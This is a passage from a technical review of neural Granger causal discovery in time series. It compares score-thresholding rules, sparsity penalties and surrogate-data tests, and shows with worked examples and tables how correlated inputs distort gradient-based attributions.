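S(i,j) / maxⱼ S(i,j) ≥ 0.15.

Liu, Gao and Jiao (2025), in *GCAD*, compare the two directions of each pair. They replace each score between different series by

max(0, S(i,j) − S(j,i)),

leave the scores of series for themselves unchanged, and then delete everything below a threshold. With k = 2 for the first rule and a threshold of 0.05 for the last, the rules give three different graphs:

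| Rule | Parents of A | Parents of B | Parents of C | Parents of D | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | none | A, C | B | A, C | 1 |
| Top 2 per target | A, C | A, C | B, C | B, C | 0.62 |
| At least 15% of the row's maximum | A, B, C, D | A, C | B | A, B, C | 0.67 |
| Subtract the reverse direction, then cut at 0.05 | none | A | B | A, B, C | 0.80 |

The F1 scores depend on the numbers chosen here, so they can't be used to rank the rules in general, but the errors are typical. The first two rules add false parents to A, and the subtraction deletes the true arrow from C to B.

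### Rules that always find a parent

A rule that compares scores only within a row always keeps at least one score, because every row has a highest one. Dividing by the maximum works especially badly for a variable without parents, because its scores are all noise of similar size and most of them exceed 15% of the largest. This is why A has four parents in the table.

Huang and colleagues' formula also mishandles negative effects, because it divides by the largest signed value rather than the largest absolute value. If the strongest influence on a target is −0.8 and the largest positive one is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.0075 when it should be 0.12.

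Wang and colleagues also tested a uniform cut. For N series and L lags, they divide each score by its row's total and keep it if the result exceeds 1/(L·N). This keeps every score above the row's average, so it also finds parents for A (A itself and C). They report that it performs about as well as top-k for moderate numbers of variables and lags, but that its precision falls as the window grows. One possible reason is that true parents raise the row's average less when there are more candidates. For example, a target might have three parents that score 1 each, and false scores that are absolute values of normal noise and average 0.05. With 50 candidates, the row's average is 0.107 and about 4 false arrows pass. With 500 candidates, the average drops to 0.056 and about 186 pass.

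Kong and colleagues sort each target's scores into n groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together, and keep the top m groups. With n = 2 and m = 1, A would again get itself and C as parents, and D would keep only C. The fraction m/n controls how dense the graph is. They set it to 1/2 for most of their datasets and to 2/3 for a simulated climate model that they knew to have many causal links. Researchers working with real data usually don't know how many links to expect.

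A fixed threshold can leave a variable without parents. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model and deletes coefficients below 0.01. The method did less well on monitoring data from servers running antivirus software, where small real effects are hard to distinguish from noise, and tuning the threshold improved the results. But tuning a threshold for accuracy requires knowing the true graph. The right threshold also depends on the amount of data. In an ordinary regression between unrelated standardized series, about 75% of the coefficients would exceed 0.01 with 1,000 samples, and about 0.2% with 100,000. The penalty that Zhao and colleagues add during training shrinks small coefficients, so fewer would exceed the threshold in their model.

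### Choosing the number of arrows

A global top-k rule keeps the k highest scores in the whole matrix. In the example, with k = 5, it correctly gives A no parents and makes one mistake, choosing B→D instead of A→D. Wang and colleagues recommend it when variables differ in how many parents they have. However, it compares scores across targets. After standardization, a target that is mostly noise has low sensitivities even to its real parents, so the rule may drop the arrows from those parents and keep false arrows to more predictable targets.

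Top-k rules of either kind work best when the user knows the true number of arrows. Suppose every variable has exactly three parents and the network ranks all of them above everything else. The accuracy of top-k per target then depends only on k:

| k | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
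| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 5 on simulated data in which variables had three parents on average. On linear data, where the network had essentially learned the structure, a k far from three changed F1 considerably. On nonlinear data, the choice of k mattered less because the ranking was already imperfect. Global top-k tended to be less sensitive to k.

The main experiments appear to use k = 3, which matches the simulator's setting. In the basic linear case with 10 variables, the method made 2.7 errors on average, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.91. These figures fit a graph with 30 arrows when the true graph has about 27.3 on average. The ranking therefore put every true parent in the top three, and all the errors came from assigning three parents to variables that had fewer.

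Reporting a fixed 30 arrows also limits precision in their experiments with hidden variables. With ten hidden variables, precision fell to 0.44. But hiding variables removes their arrows from the graph of recorded variables, which left only about 13.3 true arrows, so any method that reports 30 would have a precision of at most 0.44. The drop is therefore not evidence that hidden common causes produced false arrows, although theory predicts that they can. Measuring that effect would require a rule that can report fewer arrows.

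### Ranks as a measure of confidence

A threshold doesn't show how certain an arrow is. Wang and colleagues looked for a measure of certainty in how the scores vary between samples. The standard deviation of the raw scores was hard to interpret because inputs with higher average scores also tended to vary more. They therefore ranked each target's candidate inputs within every sample and computed the mean and standard deviation of the ranks. In simulations with 5 variables and 2 lags, true arrows had higher average ranks and lower standard deviations.

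Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of ranks. With 10 candidates ranked from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest), an input with an average rank of 9.5 must be near the top in almost every sample, so its standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.1. An input with an average rank of 5.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5. The standard deviation may therefore provide little information beyond the average.

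The experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues report that using the mean and variance of ranks with global top-k gave more accurate graphs than using raw averages with top-k per target. Adding the variance brought no improvement over average ranks alone, so the gain seems to come from using ranks and from letting the number of parents vary.

Rank variation measures how much an input's importance changes from one window to the next, not uncertainty about the arrow, and more data would not reduce it. In the earlier example where a hidden variable drives both A and B, the best forecast of B depends only on A, so the false arrow ranks first in every sample and gets the highest possible confidence, while a real cause that acts only occasionally gets low confidence. Retraining the network on resampled stretches of the data would better test whether an arrow depends on chance features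 of the sample, though it would not expose the hidden variable either.

### Comparing directions

Liu, Gao and Jiao base their subtraction on the premise that causality "must be unidirectional". They treat equal scores in both directions as a sign that the two series are merely similar. But Zhao and colleagues note that feedback loops, such as the one between predators and prey, are valid as long as every arrow runs from an earlier time to a later one. The subtraction always removes at least one arrow of a loop, and it removes both if the two scores are equal.

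Subtracting the two scores of a pair can also delete the true arrow and keep the false one. Liu and colleagues differentiate the squared forecast error instead of the forecast, so each score equals the sensitivity multiplied by twice the size of the error. Suppose X drives Y, and the network's forecast of Y has a sensitivity of 0.1 to X, while its forecast of X has a spurious sensitivity of 0.04 to Y. If the forecast errors are normal with standard deviations of 0.2 for Y and 1 for X, the average scores are about 0.03 for the true arrow and 0.06 for the false one. Subtracting the smaller score from the larger leaves only the false arrow, from Y to X.

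Liu and colleagues built the method to detect anomalies by comparing each window's graph with a typical one. Removing the subtraction and threshold lowered the AUPRC from 0.750 to 0.692 on one dataset and from 0.776 to 0.768 on another. This supports using the step to detect anomalies, but a graph can help detect changes even if it leaves out half of every feedback loop. They did not test the method against known causal graphs.

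Generalized vector autoregression (GVAR), a neural method by Ričards Marcinkevičs and Julia Vogt, instead chooses the threshold by training two models, one on the original data and one on the same data in reverse order. Reversing time should reverse the arrows, so GVAR tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one at which the graph from the original data agrees best with the graph from the reversed data once the latter's arrows are flipped.

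This does not require a known graph or number of parents, but reversing the data rarely just reverses the links. In the three-variable chain, X1 drives X2 with a coefficient of 0.8, and X2 does not drive X1. When the data are reversed and the forecaster uses one step, the best predictor of X1 has a sensitivity of 0.49 to X2, as expected. But the best predictor of X2 also has a sensitivity of 0.40 to X1, because X1 changes slowly and its later values contain information about its earlier ones. The two graphs agree only if the threshold for the reversed data is between 0.40 and 0.49.

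### Surrogate data

Another way to set a threshold is to measure how high the scores get when there are no causal links to find. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* does this with surrogate data, which are artificial series made from the real ones. The method uses a Fourier transform to split each series into waves of different frequencies, gives each wave a random phase without changing its strength, and adds the waves up again. Keeping the strengths preserves nearly all of each series' autocorrelation, and randomizing the phases separately for each series makes the surrogates unrelated to one another.

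The method then trains a new network on each of N surrogate datasets. The p-value of an arrow is the share of these networks in which its score is at least as high as its original score. With thousands of candidates, many would pass a 5% test by chance, so the method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.05·r/M, and accepts the first r arrows. For valid and independent p-values, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted arrows at or below 5%.

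An older approach shifts the series in time relative to one another, which can leave periodic series partly aligned. On three industrial datasets, adding the phase-randomized test to GCD improved F1 by 2.7 to 10%, compared with 0.6 to 5% for time shifts. The advantage should disappear for an exact daily cycle, because changing the phase of a single wave is the same as shifting it.

With too few surrogates, absent arrows can pass the test even after correction. Under the formula above, an arrow that scores higher than all N surrogates has a p-value of exactly zero, which survives any correction. An absent arrow does this with a probability of about 1/(N+1). With 40 series, four parents each and 20 surrogates, about 69 of the 1,440 absent arrows would pass. The usual remedy is to add 1 to both the count and N, so that no p-value is zero. The 160 real arrows can then pass on their own only if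 their p-values are at most 0.005, which requires at least 199 surrogates and as many retrained networks.

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that the series are unrelated, but it does not establish a direct arrow. The imperfect forecaster of the chain had a sensitivity of 0.2 to X1(t−2), although X1 affects X3 only through X2. In the surrogates, X1 and X3 have no connection, so the scores from X1 to X3 are close to zero and the false arrow looks highly significant. An arrow that comes from a hidden common cause looks significant for the same reason.

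Even the noise level in the surrogates can be wrong. Coefficients are harder to estimate when inputs are correlated, and the surrogates remove that correlation. Suppose a linear model includes a parent that explains 10% of the target's variance and a non-parent whose correlation with that parent is 0.95. The non-parent's coefficient is then about three times as variable as in the surrogates. Before any correction for multiple testing, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would produce the false arrow about half the time.

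The test errs in the opposite direction for a series' influence on itself, which therefore needs a separate test. In the chain, X1 depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.9, and its surrogates have the same autocorrelation. Networks trained on the surrogates would learn about the same coefficient, so the p-value would be near 0.5 and the test would delete the true arrow from X1 to itself.

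A better null hypothesis would remove only the arrow in question. One could train a forecaster that cannot use source j to predict target i, simulate new data from it with resampled errors, and retrain the full network on the result. The simulated data would keep the other relationships, including indirect paths from j to i and correlations between inputs. But each arrow needs its own simulations, so 40 series with 199 simulations per arrow would take more than 300,000 training runs. This is practical only for a short list of arrows that have already passed a faster test.

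## Training a network so that its sensitivities are sparse

An ordinary forecaster leaves almost every sensitivity slightly different from zero, which is why its scores need a threshold. An alternative is to change the training, so that the network keeps a dependence only if it improves the forecasts enough. The loss then becomes

average squared forecast error + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The methods differ in whether they penalize weights, coefficients or the sensitivities themselves.

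### Penalties on the first layer

For each target's network, Tank and colleagues used the penalty

Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖,

where Wⱼ contains all the first-layer weights from series j, at every lag, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Grouping the weights this way makes them reach zero together, which removes the whole series. A second version also penalizes the weights from lag 2 onward, from lag 3 onward, and so on, so that long lags cost most. It finds a longest lag for each series but keeps all the shorter ones, so a cause that acts only at lag 7 would also appear at lags 1 to 6.

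The design needs a separate network for each target because a joint network uses the same first-layer weights to predict every target. In the three-variable chain, a joint network's weights for X1 would have to stay nonzero because X1 drives itself and X2, so they could not show whether X1 also drives X3.

Even in separate networks, small first-layer weights do not guarantee a small influence. In a ReLU network, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every forecast unchanged but cuts the penalty by 90%. Poonia, Divo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs*, warn that later layers can amplify a signal that the penalty has only dampened. Their method, which trains one recurrent network per series, therefore sets weak groups to exactly zero. After each ordinary training step it multiplies Wⱼ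 by

max(0, 1 − ληαⱼ / ‖Wⱼ‖),

where η is the learning rate and αⱼ is a learned number that controls how fast series j shrinks. Tank and colleagues used a similar step without αⱼ. No later layer can amplify an exact zero, but the effective strength of λ still depends on how the network divides its weights between layers.

### Why absolute values produce zeros

Take a linear model with standardized, uncorrelated inputs, and let a be the coefficient of one input that minimizes the squared error. Changing it to w raises the average squared error by (w − a)². With a penalty of λ|w|, the best choice is

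w = sign(a) · max(0, |a| − λ/2),

and with a penalty of λw² it is

w = a / (1 + λ).

The difference comes from the slopes near zero. The slope of λ|w| stays at λ however small w becomes, so it can outweigh a small remaining improvement in the forecast. The slope of λw² is 2λw, which approaches zero as w does. Tank and colleagues' group penalty is not squared, so it behaves like the absolute value.

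| Input | No penalty | Absolute, λ = 0.1 | Absolute, λ = 0.3 | Squared, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong parent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Weak parent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant input | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |

The absolute (L1) penalty works here like a threshold of λ/2 applied during training. Neither penalty moves a weaker input above a stronger one, so neither can correct a ranking error in this simple setting. Any improvement in the ranking has to come from correlated inputs or from the nonlinear parts of a network.

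### Coefficients that change with the data

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, kept the form of a linear autoregression but let its coefficients vary. Their model, GVAR, is

x(t) = Σₖ Ψₖ(x(t−k)) · x(t−k) + noise,

where a separate network for each lag k computes the N×N coefficient table Ψₖ from the values at that lag. The loss is

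average squared error + λ · average of R(Ψ) + γ · average of ‖Ψ(t+1) − Ψ(t)‖².

R is half the sum of the absolute coefficients plus half the sum of their squares. The last term, weighted by γ, discourages coefficients from changing between time steps, and a very large γ makes the model an ordinary linear one. Unlike the size of a weight group, a coefficient has a sign, so it can show whether one series raises or lowers another.

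But these coefficients are not sensitivities. The function x² is x times x, so its coefficient is x, while its derivative is 2x. The coefficients are also not unique. Suppose the target is 0.5·x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant. The obvious coefficients are 0.5 and 0, but a flexible network could instead use 0.5 on x₁ when |x₁| > |x₂|, and otherwise use 0.5·x₁/x₂ on x₂. The forecasts are identical. For independent standard normal inputs, the average sum of absolute coefficients falls from 0.50 to 0.36, and the squared part of R also falls, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the version that includes the irrelevant input. Only the smoothing term penalizes that version more, because its coefficients change abruptly. The sensitivities are 0.5 and 0 in both versions.

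GVAR extends a model that had a penalty to keep coefficients close to gradients, but Marcinkevičs and Vogt replaced that penalty with the smoothing term. GVAR also adds up separate contributions from each lag, so it cannot represent a product of values at different lags. The model is large, too. With 100 series, each lag's network has 10,000 outputs, and the time-reversal check requires a second set of networks.

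### Penalizing the Jacobian itself

Suryadi and colleagues used the Jacobian only to interpret the trained network. Their method, Jacobian Granger causality (JGC), trains one network per target, in which each input at each lag is first multiplied by a single weight wₖ, its gate. The penalty, λ·Σ|wₖ|, applies only to the gates, so later layers can still compensate for a small one. The Jacobian at least takes those layers into account.

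The published version, *Granger causality using Jacobian in neural networks* (Suryadi, Chew and Ong, 2023), argues for including the other series' values at the target's own time step as inputs. This removes some false arrows and creates others. In the earlier example, where Z drives Y after one step and Y drives X within the same step, the best predictor of X(t) becomes 0.8·Y(t), so the false arrow from Z to X disappears. But the best predictor of Y(t) becomes 0.30·Z(t−1) + 0.49·X(t), which adds a false arrow from X to Y.

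Zhou and colleagues put the Jacobian into the loss. Their method, JRNGC, trains one network for all targets with one of two penalties, each averaged over the data:

L1: λ · Σ |∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂xⱼ(t−ℓ)|

Squared Frobenius: λ · Σ (∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂xⱼ(t−ℓ))²

The sums run over all targets, sources and lags, so the second penalty is λ times the total gradient energy. Both penalties depend only on the function that the network computes, so rescaling its layers without changing that function cannot reduce them. They also penalize roughness directly. Removing the spurious sine term from the earlier forecaster of X3 would lower both the forecast error and the penalty.

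The cost is in computing the full Jacobian at every training step. For the squared penalty, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid most of this work with a random projection. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per output, add up the outputs with v as weights, and differentiate the total in a single backward pass. With C outputs,

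‖J‖² = C · E[‖vJ‖²],

because the products of different rows average to zero. For the chain, the exact value is 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.5² = 1.70. A single projection can give anything from 0 to 4.35, but the average is 1.70, and the errors tend to cancel across the samples in a training batch. With batches of 100 images, Hoffman and colleagues found one projection almost as good as the exact calculation, at about 1.3 times the cost of ordinary training.

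Their formula for the estimate omits the factor C, although their algorithm includes it, and Zhou and colleagues repeat the formula without it. Tuning λ can compensate for the missing factor on any one dataset. But without C, the same λ would give a penalty ten times weaker, relative to the true norm, for 100 series than for 10.

The projection does not work for L1, since positive and negative sensitivities cancel before one can take absolute values. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on 100 series:

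| Method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| JRNGC, squared penalty | 0.033 |
| Separate networks with a first-layer penalty | 0.217 |
| JGC | 2.333 |
| JRNGC, L1 penalty | 9.799 |

The L1 penalty, which can produce zeros, therefore takes about 300 times as long as the penalty that only shrinks sensitivities. A faster way to estimate it is to pick one target at random for each window, add up the absolute values of its sensitivities and multiply by the number of targets. The average of these estimates is exactly the L1 penalty, though individual estimates would be noisy.

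Even an L1 penalty does not make the sensitivities exactly zero. Each sensitivity depends on many weights, so no simple step like the one for Wⱼ can set it to zero, and ordinary training steps keep overshooting zero by small amounts. Zhou and colleagues therefore use surrogate data to set a threshold.

### The running time of GCD

GCD, from *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, also applies an L1 penalty to the gradients of a single network. It averages absolute gradients over lags to get one score GC(i,j) per pair, then minimizes

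average squared error + λ · Σ GC(i,j).

On a simulated chemical plant with 31 variables, GCD had 64,543 parameters and trained in 72 seconds. Separate networks with a first-layer penalty had 486,715 parameters and trained in 114 seconds. GVAR had about a million parameters and trained in 131 seconds.

These times appear to leave out the surrogate test. At 0.036 seconds per epoch, 72 seconds is about 2,000 epochs, which matches one training run. With 199 surrogates, GCD would need 200 runs, or about four hours. The paper's complexity analysis does include the surrogates. By that analysis, GCD needs less computation when there are more series than training runs, which would rarely be true with that many surrogates.

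### A penalty on an internal graph

GeoDCD, the 2026 method of Yan and colleagues, penalizes neither first-layer weights nor sensitivities. It groups variables by location into patches, encodes their histories with a transformer, and passes the result through a learned adjacency matrix, a table of connection strengths. Its loss is

average squared error + λ · ‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of that matrix and λ is 0.01. Yan and colleagues build the matrix from four shared patterns, which keeps the number of parameters down. They compute the Jacobian only after training.

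A sparse matrix inside the network does not ensure a sparse Jacobian. Variables can belong partly to several patches, so one variable may influence another even if most entries of the matrix are zero. Yan and colleagues accordingly describe a nonzero score as a local sensitivity "within the fitted predictive model". Their formula for the score uses only the derivative with respect to the source's latest value. Taken literally, the formula would miss a cause that acts only after a longer delay, although they describe the score elsewhere as covering the input history.

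Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, reaching 10.2 hours for 3,834 points on the road network of Greater Los Angeles. The Jacobian grows faster, and has about 110 million entries per window for the 10,512 points of the sea-level pressure grid. Yan and colleagues list the amount of computation it requires among the method's limitations.

### The penalty strength as part of the answer

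The λ chosen for an L1 penalty largely determines how many arrows are drawn. In simulations, the known graph can guide the choice. Suryadi and colleagues used the λ with the highest average AUPRC for each method they compared. Zhou and colleagues' tuned values range from 0.00001 to 1. Tank and colleagues trained networks over a range of λ and calculated AUROC from the arrows that remained at each value. Their AUROC therefore describes a series of trained networks, whereas the AUROC of a method applied to an ordinary forecaster describes a single network.

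Without a known graph, λ can be chosen to minimize forecast error on new data, but this tends to leave too many arrows. Suppose we have 1,000 samples of a target with three parents, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and noise of variance 1. Another 97 inputs are irrelevant, and all 100 inputs are standardized and independent. The expected forecast error is lowest at a λ of about 0.10, where about 11 of the irrelevant inputs keep nonzero coefficients, so most of the arrows are false. Raising λ to 0.19 would remove nearly all of these false arrows and keep the three parents, but it would also shrink the parents' coefficients further and make the forecasts worse.

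Hoffman and colleagues penalized the size of the Jacobian while training a network to recognize handwritten digits. The penalty cut it from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. A classifier can shrink all its output scores without changing which is highest, but a forecasting model that shrank its sensitivities that much would predict values close to the mean.

GCD's F1 on three industrial datasets changed little for λ between 0.001 and 0.1 and fell at more extreme values. This is reassuring for those datasets, but the effect of a given λ depends on the inputs' units. Converting an input from bar to pascals divides its sensitivity by 100,000, so a Jacobian penalty barely affects it. The inputs therefore need a common scale. Publishing the graphs for several values of λ would also help readers see which arrows depend on the choice.

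### A joint network without a sparsity penalty

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, question whether a network needs such a penalty. They trained one network to forecast all the series, using dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, and weight decay, which penalizes the squared weights. They set one series' past to zero and checked whether the forecasts of each target got worse. They repeated this with different dropout patterns and scored the arrow from that series to each target by the share of repetitions in which the full input gave the smaller error.

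They compared three training losses, each with weight decay added:

- the forecast error with all series present;
- that error plus the error with some series randomly removed;
- only the error with some series removed.

The first test used three series of 1,000 steps, on three random datasets for each structure:

| Structure | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (A→B→C) | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 0.89 ± 0.16 |
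| Fork (A→B, A→C) | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Collider (A→C, B→C) | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The chain's AUROC is consistent with two perfect rankings and one of about 0.63. Sultan and Ombao also report that networks trained with all series present learned the structure of a linear system with three lags (averaged over four runs) and of Lorenz-96, a simplified atmospheric model, with 20 variables (two runs). They applied the method to brain recordings from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy controls, and found weaker connections from frontal to temporal and central regions in the patients. This difference does not test the method, because the true graph for these recordings is unknown.

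The evidence is limited, but the result is plausible because an L1 penalty did not change the ranking in the simple linear case above. The network is also still penalized without L1. Hoffman and colleagues note that, for a linear model, the squared Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay. The experiments therefore suggest that L1 is unnecessary for ranking arrows in small systems with plenty of data. They are weaker evidence about 100 series with short recordings, where limiting the number of inputs should matter more.

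Comparing errors requires no derivatives or further training. For each dropout pattern, testing 100 series takes 101 forward passes over the test data, because a single pass with one source removed measures its effect on every target. However, the repetitions share the same network and test data. If removing an irrelevant series happened to raise the error slightly every time, its arrow would get the highest possible score.

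Unlike Sultan and Ombao's method, a classical Granger test also refits the model after removing a series. The earlier imperfect forecaster of X3 in the chain was 0.25·X2(t−1) + 0.2·X1(t−2). Setting X1's past to zero raises its error variance from 1.06 to 1.27, so their comparison produces an arrow from X1 to X3. A model refitted without X1 would put all its weight on X2 and have an error variance of 1.00.

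## Correlated inputs

In the three-variable chain, the imperfect forecaster still predicted X3 well even though part of its attribution went to X1(t−2), because X1(t−2) and X2(t−1) have a correlation of 0.88. The more closely two inputs move together, the less the forecasts depend on which of them the network uses. If the dependence between inputs is exact, the data do not determine the gradients, and if it is nearly exact, estimating them takes far more data. An input unrelated to the target can also get a high score if it is correlated with the noise in another input and the network uses it to cancel that noise.

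### Exact dependence

Suppose that X2 = δ·X1 in every sample, perhaps because the two series record the same pressure in different units. Then the models

f₁ = β·x₂

f₃ = β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁)

always give the same forecast, since the bracket is zero. But the sensitivity to x₁ is 0 in f₁ and −γδ in f₃, and γ can be any number. More data from the same process would not narrow the range. The data determine only the joint effect: raising x₁ by 1 and x₂ by δ changes both forecasts by βδ.

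Such dependence arises easily in time series. A dataset may contain a total along with its components, or a monthly figure repeated on every day of the month. A sinusoid with angular frequency ω satisfies x(t) = 2cos(ω)·x(t−1) − x(t−2), so any three successive lags of it are dependent. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires data that fill a rectangle, which excludes all these cases.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses f₁ and f₃ to argue that most attribution methods are unsound for forecasters. It proposes two conditions. On-manifold evaluation requires equal scores for any two models that agree on all inputs that can occur. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any input that is independent of the forecast given the other inputs. A third model, f₂ = β·x₂ + γ·x₁, tests whether a method can detect a real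 dependence on x₁. For the comparison of f₁ with f₂, X2 equals δ·X1 plus noise, so the two inputs are correlated but distinct.

The paper reports these scores for X1:

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be positive) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
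| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first four methods perturb the inputs and the last four use derivatives. All eight give X1 a positive score under f₃. The paper also counts TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ as an error, although almost any threshold would remove it.

The first three methods build on SHAP, which adds an input to various subsets of the others and averages the change in the prediction. Inputs outside the subset still need values. The marginal version draws them regardless of the inputs in the subset, and the conditional version draws values that are typical given those inputs. Under f₃, marginal draws break the relation X2 = δ·X1, so the bracket is no longer zero and X1 gets a score.

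The paper's general claims go further than its results. It proves that a score based on X1 alone cannot always distinguish f₁ from f₂, because with γ = −2βδ the average forecast given X1 varies equally in both. It also claims that SHAP, TimeSHAP and gradients give X1 a nonzero score under f₁, but in the table KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all the gradient methods give it exactly zero. The criticism holds for conditional SHAP, where x₁ helps to predict the missing x₂.

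The paper's definition of a dependency has a more basic problem. The paper draws an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two are dependent given all the other inputs. If X1 exactly determines X2, it also determines the forecast. Once X1 is known, neither X2 nor the forecast can vary, so X2 also loses its arrow under this definition, but the paper's diagram keeps it.

A fourth model shows that this is unavoidable. The model f₄ = βδ·x₁ ignores x₂ but agrees with f₁ on all the data, so on-manifold evaluation must give both models the same scores. Any method that gives X2 an arrow under f₁ must therefore give it one under f₄ too. The data provide no basis for choosing between the inputs, so if the two conditions hold, neither gets an arrow, even though the forecast varies with both.

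Whether the gradient is wrong about f₃ depends on whether the graph is meant to describe the network or the process. If the sensor for X1 failed while the other kept working, the forecasts of f₃ would change and those of f₁ would not. A sensitivity of −γδ therefore correctly describes the network, and on-manifold evaluation would hide a difference that matters in practice. However, the sensitivity provides no evidence about the process. The safest course is to merge the two inputs before training and draw one arrow from the pair.

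### Near-dependence

Most correlated inputs vary a little independently of each other, so enough data would determine their coefficients. In a linear regression on two standardized inputs with correlation ρ, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to

1 / (1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.99 this factor is about 50, so matching the precision of uncorrelated inputs takes about 50 times as much data.

Suppose the target is 0.5·x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and x₂ is not a parent but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of each coefficient is 0.22, compared with 0.03 if the inputs were uncorrelated, and x₂ gets the larger coefficient in about 13% of datasets. The sum of the coefficients is still accurate to about 0.03, because an error in one almost offsets the error in the other. Forecasting accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because moving the whole coefficient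 from x₁ to x₂ raises the error variance only from 1.000 to 1.005.

Training can blur the distinction between correlated inputs even with unlimited data. When gradient descent starts from zero in this example, it learns the sum of the two coefficients about 200 times as fast as their difference, because the inputs rarely differ much. If training stops when the sum is within 1% of its final value, the coefficients are about 0.25 and 0.24. A neural network trained with an adaptive optimizer would follow a different path, but early stopping can still split an effect between correlated inputs in this way.

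### How scores spread over neighbouring lags

A slowly changing series produces near-duplicate inputs, since its value at one lag is close to its values at the adjacent lags. If each value depends on the past only through the previous value, with correlation φ, the variance factor for a lag in the middle of the window is (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²). At φ = 0.99 this is about 100, twice the factor for an input with only one correlated neighbour, because a middle lag has a neighbour on each side.

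Take a standardized series s with φ = 0.95 and a target equal to 0.5·s(t−3) plus noise of variance 1. A linear forecaster with a window of five lags gives these absolute coefficients:

| Training | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unlimited data | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| No penalty, 1,000 samples (average) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 0.1, unlimited data | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
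| Absolute penalty, λ = 0.1, unlimited data | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty spreads the credit because it is smaller when two inputs share the weight. Two coefficients of 0.25 have a sum of squares of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for a single coefficient of 0.5. Their sum of absolute values is 0.5 either way, so an absolute (L1) penalty is no smaller with sharing, and the fit selects lag 3 because its forecast error is slightly lower.

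Smearing does more harm to a lag-resolved graph than to a summary graph. Under the squared penalty, the five coefficients still add up to 0.49, so summing over lags recovers nearly the whole effect, while taking the maximum loses more than half of it. A rule that keeps the top three inputs would select lags 2, 3 and 4 of s and leave out a different series with a real coefficient of 0.08.

The advantage of L1 is smaller in a finite sample. For the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.99, a λ of 0.1 and 1,000 samples, L1 removes the false input in about 54% of datasets and the true one in about 2%. It keeps both in the rest. The false input ranks first in 13% of datasets with either kind of penalty, the same as with no penalty.

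With three or more inputs, a penalty can also reverse the ranking. Let the target be 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent measurements from two weather stations. Let x₃ be a regional index equal to 0.7·x₁ + 0.7·x₂ plus a little noise, so that all three inputs have variance 1. The index is not a parent. With unlimited data and λ = 0.05, the coefficients are:

| Penalty | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
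|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Absolute | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The L1 penalty shifts weight to the index because one coefficient of about 0.7 on it can replace two coefficients of 0.5, with a slightly larger forecast error. The false arrow then scores four times as high as either true one. For uncorrelated inputs, the penalty at worst removed weak parents, but here it raises the score of an input that is not a parent, and only a smaller λ would correct the error.

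### When strong correlation helps

Correlation among the causes can also stop a model from using other inputs. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies when a transformer relies on a target's causes and when it relies on the target's effects, which also predict it. The paper analyses a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain. If the causes are strongly correlated, gradient descent can converge to a predictor that uses almost only the causes.

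Zhang and colleagues describe how weights along the direction that the causes share grow quickly while the other weights stay small, and how attention then shifts from the effects toward the causes. They prove convergence under what they call a dominant-coordinate condition and demonstrate the behaviour on simulated and real data, including vision and language tasks.

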